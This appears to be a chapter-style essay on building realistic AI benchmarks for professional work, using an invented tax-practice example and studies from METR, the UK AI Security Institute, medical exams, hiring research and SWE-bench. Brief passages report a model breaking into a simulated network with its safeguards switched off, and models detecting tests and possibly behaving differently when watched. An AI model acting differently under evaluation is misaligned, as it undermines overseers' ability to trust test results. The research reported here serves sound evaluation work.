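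Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, suggest that linking many steps into one task can lower a model's score. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026, succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking challenges that each tested a skill in isolation. On a simulated attack with 32 linked steps, it finished 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The steps were different problems from the isolated challenges, so length may not explain the whole difference.

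In most test environments, nothing changes unless the system changes it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one of five differences between real work and the tasks of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The other four are that, in METR's tasks, scoring is automatic, there are no other agents, resources are plentiful and single mistakes don't ruin the result. A changing environment is one of the easier features to restore. In the tax practice, a script could deliver a corrected income form after the system has drafted the return, and the builder could then check whether the system updates the draft.

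Tasks seldom include a penalty for mistakes, partly because failed attempts by human testers cost money. GDPval's win rate, for example, counts every loss the same, however serious the mistake. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to look again at work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", but about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Roughly 3% were "catastrophic", which covers mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Two systems with equal win rates could therefore carry very different risks.

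Simplifying feedback can raise or lower scores. Kwa and colleagues found that models often couldn't determine whether their answers were right when they had no easy way to check, such as a set of software tests. Tax preparers often work without such a check, since the tax authority may not object to a return until long after they file it, so a task that supplies a checker is easier than their work. But junior preparers also get comments on their drafts from someone more experienced, so a task that allows one attempt and gives no comments is harder in that respect.

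### A network with nobody defending it

The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a result that depends on several of these choices. The institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network, to test whether models can break in by themselves. Unlike many hacking exercises, Zero Energy contains no deliberately planted weakness, and its design went through a security review, so the models had to find a weakness as well as exploit it.

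GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network on all 12 runs. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). No security team was watching the network, the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, and a setup error gave the model more access at the start than intended.

Each of these limits a different claim. Defenders might notice and cut off an intruder within five hours, so the result doesn't show that the model could get through a well-guarded network. Because of the setup error, it also doesn't show that the model would have succeeded from the intended starting point. The safeguards matter only for claims about the public version, as with the tasks that safety filters blocked in GDPx.

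The result still justifies concern. Many small firms presumably have nobody watching their networks at night, so a network without defenders is close to what they have. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to reassess their resilience now. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never broke in, so it would probably also fail against a similar network with defenders.

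### Principles for choosing

A benchmark builder can't keep every feature of the work, and the table doesn't show which features matter for a particular claim. Three older ideas from psychology, training and exam design help identify them.

The psychologist Egon Brunswik objected that his colleagues took care over sampling people but invented the situations they put them in. He proposed *representative design*, in which the experimenter also samples situations from the surroundings where people normally act. To study how people judge size, he had someone stop a student at intervals during her ordinary days and ask about the size of whatever she was looking at. In a laboratory he could have varied size and distance separately, but in everyday life such cues occur together in particular patterns, which people learn to rely on.

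Problems in tax files also tend to occur together. A client who runs a café is more likely than a salaried clerk to have both missing receipts and unclear expenses, and a preparer who sees missing receipts will look for unclear expenses. If a benchmark builder takes tidy files and deletes receipts at random, the result may be just as incomplete as real files but lack the clues that preparers use. Starting from real files avoids this problem, but the builder must still decide what to remove for reasons of privacy or cost, and a representative sample will contain few of the rare cases that cause the worst losses.

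Designers of training simulators distinguish *physical fidelity*, how much a simulator looks and feels like the real thing, from *functional fidelity*, whether it responds in the same way and requires the same decisions. Trainees can often do without physical fidelity. In a trial that Matsumoto and colleagues published in 2002, medical students practised a urological procedure either on a commercial model costing thousands of dollars or on one made with a cup and drinking straws for about $20. The two groups did about equally well afterwards, and both did better than students who were taught without hands-on practice. For the tax benchmark, this suggests that the imitation software doesn't need to look like the tax practice's own. But if the real software rejects a return with a missing identity number, the imitation should too.

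A detail that is superficial for a person may be important for a model. Replacing a screen with typed commands hardly changes a preparer's decisions, but METR (2026) found that models' *time horizons* (the length of task, in human working time, that they complete half the time) were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks than for software and research tasks. Poor perception was one reason. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are in a test. Girit, Hariharan and Shor report in METR's research notes that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of alignment from tests of capability, often because an environment looks fake. A realistic appearance therefore matters more when testing whether a system would hide an error from a client than when testing whether it can add up receipts.

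Robert Mislevy and colleagues developed *evidence-centred design* at the Educational Testing Service. The test designer first writes down the claim that the score should support about the person, then what behaviour would be evidence for that claim, and then what kind of task would bring out that behaviour. Each kind of task has *characteristic features*, which every example must have because the evidence depends on them, and *variable features*, which the designer may change to adjust the task's difficulty or setting.

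If the claim is that a system can decide unclear items from clients' own records, every task needs an item whose treatment depends on a fact that isn't in the prompt but that the system can find in the file or get by asking. The type of shop, the sums of money and the number of pages can vary. If the claim is only that the system applies the rules correctly once it has the facts, the builder can put the missing fact in the prompt. The method also requires designers to list the skills that a task requires but the claim doesn't mention, such as reading bad handwriting, so that they can remove them from the task or test them separately.

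As a working rule, these ideas suggest keeping a feature if removing it would change which systems succeed or why they succeed. The first condition covers both how systems rank and whether a given system passes at all. The deadline in Anna's case meets it, since one model found the deadline every time and the other never did. The second condition covers cases where the score stays the same but a different ability produces it. A system that finds missing income because the prompt told it to look would get the same mark as one that looked without being told, but only the second has shown the ability the practice needs.

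### How well can builders guess?

The rule depends on results that builders don't have when they write the tasks, so in practice they guess which features matter. The most thorough published check on such guesses is in METR's time-horizon paper of March 2025. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 "messiness" factors that they expected to make real tasks harder for AI, including irreversible mistakes, a changing environment, unstated scoring rules, the need to seek out information, and real-time coordination. Two contractors and a researcher marked each factor as present or absent in METR's longer tasks, which were mainly in software and machine learning. Each task's score was the number of factors present, from 0 to 16.

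Models did worse on messier tasks than the length of the tasks would predict. Each extra point on the messiness score was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower, and messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation. However, models improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. On tasks of under an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half.

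The tasks were fairly tidy even in the messier half. The average messiness score was 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The drop of 8 percentage points in success rate per point of messiness shouldn't be extended that far. Going from 3.2 to 15 would lower the success rate by about 95 percentage points, and few models had success rates that high to begin with. Kwa and colleagues also warn that they chose factors they thought would trouble the models of the time, so the link between messiness and success may be weaker for much older or newer models. The ratings also compare different tasks, so a messy task may be hard for some reason that isn't on the list.

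They also directly changed one task, which was to find a fact in a report somewhere in a set of folders. In the messier version, the files had meaningless names and the prompt no longer said which report to look in. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but to the researchers' surprise, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model rose from 34% to 50%. The original prompt mentioned the "AR report", while the file's name contained "ARA report", so o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. When the prompt didn't name the report, o1 searched more widely.

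One task is limited evidence, and Kwa and colleagues made only about a hundred runs across its two versions. If they split the runs evenly, the margin of error on the 16-point gap is about 19 points. The transcripts are more convincing than the percentages because they show how a hint that helped people could mislead a model. A builder who relied on human testers would have expected the hint to help the model too.

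In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin considers the tasks so unrealistic that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will replace workers. No model exceeded 30% on the messier half of the tasks, which he argues should have been the headline. He also objects to the human times behind the graph because they came from small numbers of contractors who didn't know the software. METR's staff fixed issues in their own code 5 to 18 times faster than contractors did. One fix took a staff member 5 minutes and a contractor 81.

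The 30% figure is a weaker objection than it looks, because the messier tasks were also longer, and length alone lowers success. The point about contractors is stronger, because METR's tasks mostly leave out knowledge of the workplace, and people clearly perform differently without it. A task that takes a contractor an hour may take five minutes for the person whose job a system would take over.

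Thomas Kwa answered such criticisms in a note for METR in January 2026. He agreed that the tasks need little context, are well defined and aren't very messy, and said that builders have to trade realism against diversity and cost. He added that developers can train models on any task that a program can mark, so a benchmark made of such tasks will overestimate real performance unless its tasks are more realistic than the ones developers train on. He still stood by the long-run trend, but put much less weight on the figure for any single model. In the data he was defending, time horizons doubled every six or seven months.

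METR's comparison suggests that AI performance improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks within the range tested. That is enough for tracking progress, but not for a claim about how long a system could do a particular person's job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now says that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and results that no program can score. The 2025 data don't show whether the trend holds for tasks that would score 12 out of 16 for messiness, and METR has since moved on to harder tasks and much stronger models.

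### A paired test

The builder of the tax benchmark can replace some of the guessing with a small experiment. It uses 60 tasks, each in two forms. The full form is the client's own file, with its gaps and duplicates, and a simulated client who answers questions. The simplified form is a page with all the relevant facts. One system attempts each form once, with no memory of the other attempt, and the marking standard is the same for both. The invented results are:

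| | Passed full form | Failed full form |
|---|---|---|
| Passed simplified form | 27 | 18 |
| Failed simplified form | 3 | 12 |

The system passed 27 + 18 = 45 of the simplified tasks, or 75%, and 27 + 3 = 30 of the full tasks, or 50%. Simplifying the tasks raised the score by 25 percentage points.

To find the margin of error, let *b* be the number of tasks that the system passed only in simplified form (18), *c* the number that it passed only in full form (3), and *n* the number of tasks (60). The standard error of the gap is

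√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(21 − 225/60) / 60 ≈ 0.069.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives 13.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 11 to 39 points. If the builder had used 60 tasks for one form and 60 unrelated tasks for the other, the same scores would have given a wider interval of about 8 to 42 points. Pairing helps because a task that is hard for a reason unrelated to the form, such as an obscure rule, is hard in both forms.

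The builder can also check whether luck could explain the gap. The 39 tasks with the same result in both forms say nothing about which form is easier. That leaves 21. If the forms were equally hard, each of these 21 would be as likely to favour one form as the other, like a coin toss. The probability that 3 or fewer would favour the full form is

(1 + 21 + 210 + 1,330) / 2²¹ = 1,562 / 2,097,152 ≈ 0.00074.

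Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives *p* ≈ 0.0015. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results like these. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap, so under the working rule the builder has to put back at least some of what they removed.

The test doesn't show which part of the full task caused the failures, so the builder should read the transcripts of the 18 tasks that the system passed only in simplified form. In some, it may have used the older of two income forms, and in others it may never have asked the client for a missing invoice. A few may have failed by chance, since systems don't always give the same answer twice. The builder should also read the transcripts of the 3 tasks that the system passed only in full form. Those results could be chance too, or the one-page summary may have left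 out a clue that was in the file, much as METR's hint misled o1.

The system passed 27 tasks in both forms, but it may have passed some of the full tasks by guessing a typical figure for the missing invoice. These passes are easy to overlook because the table of results doesn't distinguish them from valid ones.

The score to report depends on the claim. The 75% supports a claim about a system that receives complete facts from a preparer, which might be how the owner plans to use it. The 50% is closer to what would happen if clients sent their files directly to the system. It isn't a success rate for real work, because the simulated client always replies and nobody pays a penalty for a mistake. If the owner is choosing between several systems, the builder should repeat the test with at least one more of them. A second system might score lower than the first on the simplified tasks but lose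 only 5 points on the full form, and so score higher there. An owner who saw only the simplified scores would then buy the wrong system.

If the 21 tasks had split almost evenly, the gap would have been small, but the interval would still have extended about 15 points in each direction, so the builder couldn't have concluded that the simplification was harmless.

To find out which features matter, the builder can restore them one at a time, starting with those that the transcripts point to. One version might add only the duplicate income form, while another might only remove the invoice and add the client who can supply it. If the duplicate form accounts for most of the drop from 75% to 50%, it belongs in every task that supports a claim about clients' own records. If replacing typed receipts with photographs of crumpled ones makes no detectable difference in a reasonably large test, the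 builder can keep the typed ones and spend the money on more tasks.

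## Balancing realism against the number of tasks

Features that matter are often expensive to keep. To turn a client's file into a realistic task, somebody has to remove the names, script the simulated client's answers and work out what a good tax return would look like. Realistic tasks also take longer to run and mark, so a fixed budget buys fewer of them, and a few tasks represent a profession poorly. If three of five client files come from cafés, a system that handles cafés well will appear to be good at tax work in general.

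American school testers faced this problem in the early 1990s, when reformers wanted to replace multiple-choice questions with long practical exercises. Linn, Burton and colleagues (1995) found in *Generalizability of New Standards Project 1993 Pilot Study Tasks in Mathematics* that a student might need 9 to 17 long exercises before teachers could be confident of the result. Each exercise took one to three hours, so the test could last 9 to 51 hours.

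### How many tasks are enough

Testers usually work this out with *generalisability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book. They treated a score as a sample from all the scores the same candidate might have got under other conditions that the tester would have accepted just as readily, such as different tasks, different markers or another day. The tester estimates how much scores vary with each condition, then calculates how many tasks or markers are needed to average out the variation.

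Suppose several AI models attempt the same tasks, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Their results vary for three reasons:

- Some models are better than others overall. Call this variance V_m.
- Some tasks are harder than others for every model. Call this V_t.
- Models do unevenly well on different tasks. One may handle foreign income and get depreciation wrong, while another does the opposite. Call this V_mt. It also includes noise, since a model may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next.

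A builder who wants to rank the models is interested in V_m. Differences in difficulty don't disturb the ranking, because every model faces the same tasks, but unevenness does. Averaging over *n* tasks divides the unevenness by *n*, which gives the *generalisability coefficient*:

V_m / (V_m + V_mt / *n*).

The coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variance in the models' average scores that comes from real differences between the models. Testers often want at least 0.8 for important decisions.

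With invented values of V_m = 0.01 and V_mt = 0.20, the coefficient is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.005) = 0.67 for 40 tasks, 0.80 for 80 and 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0005) = 0.95 for 400. A V_m of 0.01 means the models' true success rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which is quite a large spread. If the standard deviation were about 3 points (V_m = 0.001), 400 tasks would give a coefficient of only 0.67.

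A buyer who needs to know how high a model scores, not only how it ranks, also has to account for task difficulty, because forty tasks that happen to be easy will raise every model's score. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on language models as markers, therefore distinguishes relative error from absolute error. For absolute error, the denominator also includes V_t / *n*. If V_t is 0.05, the coefficients fall slightly, to 0.62 for 40 tasks and 0.94 for 400.

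### One case says little about the next

People who set medical exams have known for decades that a doctor who handles one case well may handle the next one badly. They call this *case specificity*. Arthur Elstein and colleagues described it in the 1970s after studying how doctors reach a diagnosis, and van der Vleuten and Swanson reported it again in 1990 for exams in which actors play the patients. According to *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, scores on different cases rarely correlate above 0.1 to 0.3. An exam needs about 10 cases to reach a reliability of 0.8 if the correlation is 0.3, and 36 if it is 0.1.

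Few realistic exams are that long. Doctors training in intensive care in Australia and New Zealand take a "Hot Case" exam, with two cases and two examiners watching each. *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine* puts its reliability at 0.42, and estimates that each candidate would need 11 cases to get above 0.8. Differences between examiners accounted for only 3.5% of the variance, so extra examiners would hardly help. (The examiners could discuss a candidate before settling their marks, which may have hidden some disagreement.)

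The same pattern appears outside medicine. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) compares three sets of school exercises with two military job tests. In one military test, 150 Marine riflemen did 35 tasks, such as setting up a helicopter landing zone, installing a field telephone and measuring distances on a map. In the other, 26 Navy machinist's mates did 11 tasks in a ship's engine room. Two retired non-commissioned officers marked each man step by step. Uneven performance across tasks accounted for 55% of the variance among the Marines and 60% in the Navy, while disagreement between markers was negligible. Shavelson and colleagues calculated that the Navy test would need 17 tasks and the Marine test 35 to reach a coefficient of about 0.80.

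A tester could reduce the unevenness by making the tasks more alike, but the test would then represent less of the job. Using similar tasks also didn't work very well in the school exercises. Students had to find out what was inside six "mystery boxes" by connecting batteries and bulbs, and different students succeeded with different boxes even though the puzzles were nearly identical.

Some of the apparent unevenness is probably chance. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, a later paper by the same group, notes that students usually do each task only once, so a tester can't tell whether a student is bad at the task or had a bad day. When 26 students did two of the science exercises twice, five months apart, 32% of the variance came from students doing consistently better on one task than on the other, and 59% came from shifts between the two occasions.

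Case specificity isn't universal either. *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students* found that cases accounted for at most about 2% of the variance in a Korean exam for medical students. Most of the variance came from the items that examiners marked within each case, so adding items would have improved that exam.

### Realism and prediction in hiring

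Employers have long had to choose between realistic hiring tests and cheap ones, and they can check later which kind better predicted job performance. In a *work sample* test, applicants do part of the job, such as repairing a machine. In a *situational judgement test*, they are given a problem at work and say what they should do, and in a *job knowledge test*, they answer questions about facts and procedures.

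Schmidt and Hunter's widely cited 1998 summary ranked work samples first among 19 hiring methods, with a correlation of 0.54 with job performance, compared with 0.48 for job knowledge tests. When Sackett and colleagues reviewed the evidence again in 2022, work samples fell to 0.33 and job knowledge tests to 0.40, with situational judgement tests at 0.26. The figure for work samples fell because they used a newer and larger collection of studies. Several other figures fell because of a statistical correction. Employers see later job performance only for the people they hire, which tends to weaken correlations, so researchers adjust them upwards. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, a follow-up by the same group, says earlier researchers applied this adjustment wrongly. Not everyone in the field accepts the new figures.

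The revised figures suggest that realism alone doesn't make a test predictive. But they come from different employers and jobs, so they don't show that a knowledge test would predict performance better than a work sample for the same job.

The comparison is fairer in studies that gave the same people both kinds of test. Lievens and Patterson (2011), in *The validity and incremental validity of knowledge tests*, followed 196 applicants in medicine who took a knowledge test, a written judgement test and a realistic simulation. All three predicted job performance, and adding the simulation improved on the prediction from the written tests alone. Patterson, Lievens and colleagues, in *The predictive validity of selection for entry into postgraduate training*, also found that a combination of the three predicted best.

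But the extra information can be expensive. *New evidence on the validity of the selection methods for recruitment* (Tiffin, Morley and colleagues, 2024) used records of more than 31,000 applicants to train as family doctors in the UK. Everyone took two written tests, and many also went to a selection centre, where they held three consultations with actors and wrote a short essay. The centre's scores had a correlation of only 0.39 with a clinical exam later in training, compared with 0.51 and 0.56 for the written tests, even though the exam was also a simulation. Adding the centre's scores to the written ones explained only another 3% to 4% of the variance in exam scores. Abolishing the centre could save around £3 million over three years.

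The small number of consultations may explain much of this. Earlier studies had put the centre's reliability at about 0.50. Dividing 0.39 by the square root of 0.50 gives 0.55, an estimate of what the correlation would have been if the centre had measured the same skills without random error. That is about the same as the correlation for the better written test, so the consultations may have been a good kind of test with too few tasks. Tiffin and colleagues suggest using the same time for more stations, each shorter. They also suggest bringing back a centre only for applicants with low written scores, among whom it was about as informative as the written tests.

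### What may not carry over to AI systems

People who know more about medicine usually treat patients better, which is partly why a cheap written test can stand in for a realistic one. AI models are trained very differently from people, and a model may answer detailed questions about tax rules correctly but still lose track of a client's file. The hiring studies are therefore weak evidence that cheap tests will predict how AI systems perform at work.

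The finding about uneven performance probably carries over better. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared AI models on several safety benchmarks and found that 58.8% of the variance came from models performing unevenly across them. The generalisability coefficient was 0.25, but its 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88 because the analysis included only five models. Medical examiners can estimate V_m from thousands of candidates, whereas a benchmark builder may have a dozen models, several of them from the same company.

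The models that people most want to compare may also be very close together. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 marks that AI judges gave to the answers of other AI systems on four sets of questions. Among systems built on ten leading models, differences between systems made up only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance on three of the four sets. Because V_m is so hard to estimate, Anand prefers to report the smallest difference between two systems that a test can reliably detect. With one run per task and a single fixed way of marking, this is about

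1.96 × √(2 V_mt / *n*).

For the invented V_mt of 0.20, the smallest detectable difference is about 20 points with 40 tasks and 6 points with 400.

The military finding that the choice of marker hardly matters may not hold for AI benchmarks. Shavelson and colleagues used trained people who checked off steps, whereas many AI benchmarks use another language model as the judge, and a judge may consistently favour some systems. Adding tasks can't average out this bias. With one judge, the coefficient cannot exceed V_m / (V_m + V_mj), where V_mj is the variance from judges favouring different systems. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, Anand estimated this ceiling at 0.60 across nine judges and 0.80 across the six most current ones. The problem nearly disappeared when judges compared two answers side by side, although the answer they saw first then won 8.6 percentage points more often.

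AI systems have an advantage as test subjects because they can repeat a task with no memory of the last attempt. Suppose 0.05 of the invented V_mt is noise between runs. Running every task five times cuts that part to 0.01 and raises the coefficient for 40 tasks from 0.67 to 0.71. More runs would add little, because the model is still good at some of the 40 tasks and bad at others. Adding tasks also helps less if they are near copies, so 400 tasks don't count as 400 separate ones if a program made them by changing the figures in ten old returns.

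### Four hundred hours for the tax practice

The builder of the tax benchmark has 400 hours of an expert's time. (All the figures are invented.) That is enough for 400 simplified tasks at one hour each or 40 realistic tasks at ten hours each. Scores on the simplified tasks overstate a system's ability by 20 percentage points, compared with 5 points for the realistic tasks.

The *standard error* is the typical distance between the score on these tasks and the score the system would get on an unlimited supply of similar ones. For a success rate *p* on *n* independent tasks, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*). At 50% success, that gives 2.5 points for the short tasks and 7.9 for the realistic ones. The *total error* also includes the overstatement:

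total error = √(overstatement² + standard error²).

| | 400 one-hour tasks | 40 ten-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Overstatement | 20 points | 5 points |
| Standard error | 2.5 points | 7.9 points |
| Total error | 20.2 points | 9.4 points |

The realistic tasks are clearly better for estimating how well the system would do in practice. The short tasks would be better only if they overstated ability by less than about 9 points, since √(9² + 2.5²) is about 9.3. Someone who looked only at margins of error would choose the wrong test, because those margins don't include the overstatement. The paired test described earlier can estimate the gap between simplified and full tasks, but not the 5-point gap between full tasks and real work.

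A smaller budget can reverse the result. With 40 hours, the builder could produce 40 short tasks or 4 realistic ones. The total error would be about 21.5 points for the short tasks and 25.5 for the realistic ones, because a score based on four results depends mostly on chance. The two designs have the same total error at 60 hours. Above that, the realistic tasks have the smaller total error, because more hours keep reducing the standard error but don't reduce the overstatement.

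The short tasks can also be better for ranking models. If they inflate every model's score by the same 20 points, the error cancels when the builder subtracts one score from another. Suppose one model is truly 8 points better than another, and V_mt is again 0.20. The better model would score higher about 99% of the time on the 400 short tasks, but only 79% of the time on the 40 realistic ones.

However, this depends on the short tasks inflating both models' scores equally. If they inflate the weaker model's score by 12 points more than the stronger model's, the weaker model will come out ahead about 90% of the time, and adding more short tasks will only make the wrong ranking more certain. This could easily happen if one developer has trained its model on many short tax questions. The paired test can reveal the problem if the builder runs it on more than one model.

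### Correcting cheap tasks with a few realistic ones

The builder can use both kinds of task. The system attempts a short version of every case and a realistic version of a few, and the builder uses the results from those few to correct the score on the rest.

Suppose the builder prepares 100 cases in short form and 30 of those, chosen at random, in realistic form as well. This uses all 400 hours. The system passes 46 of the 70 cases prepared only in short form, or 66%. On the 30 cases prepared in both forms, it passes 20 of the short versions and 15 of the realistic ones, a drop of 17 percentage points. Subtracting that drop from 66% gives a corrected score of 49%.

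Statisticians call this method *prediction-powered inference*. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply it to machine translation, where the expensive measure is human judgement and the cheap one is an automatic score. Let *g* be the result on the short form of a case and *z* the result on the realistic form. With *U* cases in short form only and *L* cases in both, the estimate is

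(λ / *U*) Σ *g* + (1 / *L*) Σ (*z* − λ*g*),

where the first sum covers the *U* cases and the second covers the *L* cases. The number λ sets how much weight the short forms get. The example used λ = 1, and λ = 0 would ignore the short forms altogether. For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average, however badly the short forms overstate ability.

The method makes no assumption about the errors in the cheap measure, but *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) points out that each case must have a known probability of getting the expensive measurement. In practice, this means drawing the 30 cases at random. If the builder instead picks the 30 clients whose papers were easiest to prepare, the gap between the forms will probably look too small, and the corrected score will be too high.

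How much the short forms help depends on how well they predict the realistic results. With the best choice of λ, the variance of the estimate is

(Var(*z*) / *L*) × (1 − ρ² *U* / (*L* + *U*)),

where ρ is the correlation between results on the two forms. If short forms are plentiful, the share of expensive cases that the builder saves is therefore about ρ². A correlation of 0.7 saves about half of them, but a correlation of 0.35, which is what the invented paired test gives, saves only 12%. Gao and colleagues note that even a negative correlation would help, since λ can be negative too. To compare two systems, the builder needs the correlation between the differences in their scores.

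In the tax example, the gain from mixing is small at best. With a correlation of 0.7, the mixed design has a standard error of 7.4 points, against 7.9 for spending everything on 40 realistic tasks. With a correlation of 0.35, the standard error is 8.7, so adding short forms gives a less precise estimate for the same money. Mixing becomes more attractive when short forms cost very little to produce. If a program helped the expert produce each one in six minutes, the same budget would cover 36 cases in both forms and 364 in short form only. With a correlation of 0.7, the standard error would then fall to 6.2 points.

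Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, give a rule for dividing the budget. Let *c* be the cost of the cheap measurement divided by the cost of the expensive one, *D* the average squared difference between their results, and *V* the variance of the expensive results. If *D* is less than *V* / (1 + *c*), the builder should take the expensive measurement on a share

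√(*c* × *D* / (*V* − *D*))

of the cases, and otherwise on all of them. For pass-or-fail results, *D* is simply the share of cases on which the two forms disagree. Here *c* is 0.1 and *V* is 0.25, so the limit is about 23%. If the forms disagree on 15% of cases, the builder should prepare the realistic form for about 39% of them. In the paired test, they disagreed on 35%, so the rule would put the whole budget into realistic tasks.

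The builder won't know *D* at the start and has to estimate it from a small trial. A poor estimate of *D* can waste part of the budget. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) warns that inaccurate cheap measurements can make the final estimate worse than it would be without them.

The builder can use realistic forms more often for some kinds of case than for others. Angelopoulos and colleagues found the largest savings where cases varied a lot in difficulty, because the expensive measurement can then be used mainly where the cheap one is likely to be wrong. In the tax practice, a short form may be nearly as good as a full file for a salaried client with one income form, but much worse for a shopkeeper with a bag of receipts. The builder could give each shopkeeper's case a 60% chance of getting a realistic form and each salaried client's case 10%, then divide each correction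 by that case's probability so that the shopkeepers don't count for too much. Every case should have some chance of getting a realistic form, or the builder would never find out if the short form was wrong about it.

Even a perfect correction only makes the score match the result on the realistic tasks, so the tax benchmark would still overstate ability by 5 points. The correction also depends on marking the realistic tasks accurately. If the expert passes returns that the tax authority would reject, that mistake will affect the scores for all 100 cases.

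## Deciding what counts as good work

The expert who marks the tax practice's realistic tasks needs a standard for a pass. One expert might pass any return with the right final figure. Another might also require working that a colleague could follow, or a return that the owner would sign and send. A system could do well by the first standard and badly by the others, so the standard partly determines what the benchmark measures.

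Builders mostly choose from four ways of scoring, and many benchmarks combine them.

| Way of scoring | Cost | Repeatability | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic scoring: a program runs tests or checks an answer key | Tests can be expensive to write well, but cost almost nothing to run | Nearly perfect | Anything that nobody wrote a test for, such as readability |
| Rubric: a grader marks the work product against a list of criteria | Hours of expert time for each task, then cheap if an AI model does the marking | Good for plain facts, worse for matters of quality | Faults that nobody listed |
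| Blind comparison: an expert chooses between unlabelled products by a system and a professional | Often an hour or more of expert time per comparison | Moderate, because experts disagree | Whether either product is good enough to use |
| Acceptance: the person who would use the product decides whether to take it | Expert time for every product, from people who are hard to recruit | Moderate | Problems that appear only after the product is in use |

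### How SWE-bench turns an issue into tests

SWE-bench, the set of real software issues, is the best-known example of automatic scoring for professional work. It relies on the way open-source projects keep their records. A user reports a bug or requests a feature in an *issue*. A developer then proposes a change to the code in a *pull request*, often with tests for the change, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned these records into tasks:

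1. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects.
2. They kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files.
3. For each one, they took the code as it stood before the change, added the developer's new tests and ran them. Then they applied the rest of the developer's change and ran the tests again.
4. They kept a task only if at least one test failed the first time and passed the second. This left 2,294 tasks.

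The system being tested gets the text of the issue and the old code, but not the tests. It succeeds if its change, or *patch*, makes the failing tests pass without breaking those that already passed. Nobody has to read the patch, and builders can apply the same procedure to other Python projects with little extra work.

The weakness of SWE-bench's tests is that developers wrote them to check one particular fix. OpenAI found that many were too specific and some were unrelated to the issue. In 2024 it had software engineers screen 1,699 of the tasks and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

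The screening still missed many faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model didn't solve them consistently. At least 59.4% of those 138 had serious faults in the tests or the description. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so a correct fix fails if it names the function anything else. In another, the developer had fixed three problems at once, and the tests check all three although the task describes only one.

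Since 59.4% of 138 is 82, at least 16% of the whole benchmark has such faults. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so a perfect programmer who had never seen the tests might have scored only a little higher.

Tests can also be too lax. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, are broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the fault that the reviewing engineers chose most often was that the tests check too little to catch an incomplete fix.

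### What maintainers would merge

Good tests show that code works, but maintainers also have to read, extend and repair it for years. In March, METR (2026) therefore studied how many test-passing patches maintainers would accept. It recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models wrote for 95 issues, and said whether they would merge each patch or request changes. Apart from a small side check, they saw only patches that had passed the tests.

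Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with decisions they made a few years earlier. To measure this, METR also gave them 47 patches that human developers had written and the projects had merged, without telling them which patches these were. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% merge rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

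After this adjustment, merge rates were about 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Across the three projects, it ranged from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Many patches had poor code quality, meaning they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code, and some failed to fix the issue even though they had passed its tests. Poor style may be quick to correct, but tests are meant to catch the other two faults.

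The gap also affected how the models compared. METR converted both the test results and the maintainers' decisions into time horizons. GPT-5 ranked second of the five models on the tests, at 39 minutes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked last, at 4 minutes, but both came out at 2 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because most of the tasks take people a similar length of time. But it found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality, which would explain GPT-5's fall. Someone choosing a model by its test results could easily have chosen one whose code maintainers would often reject.

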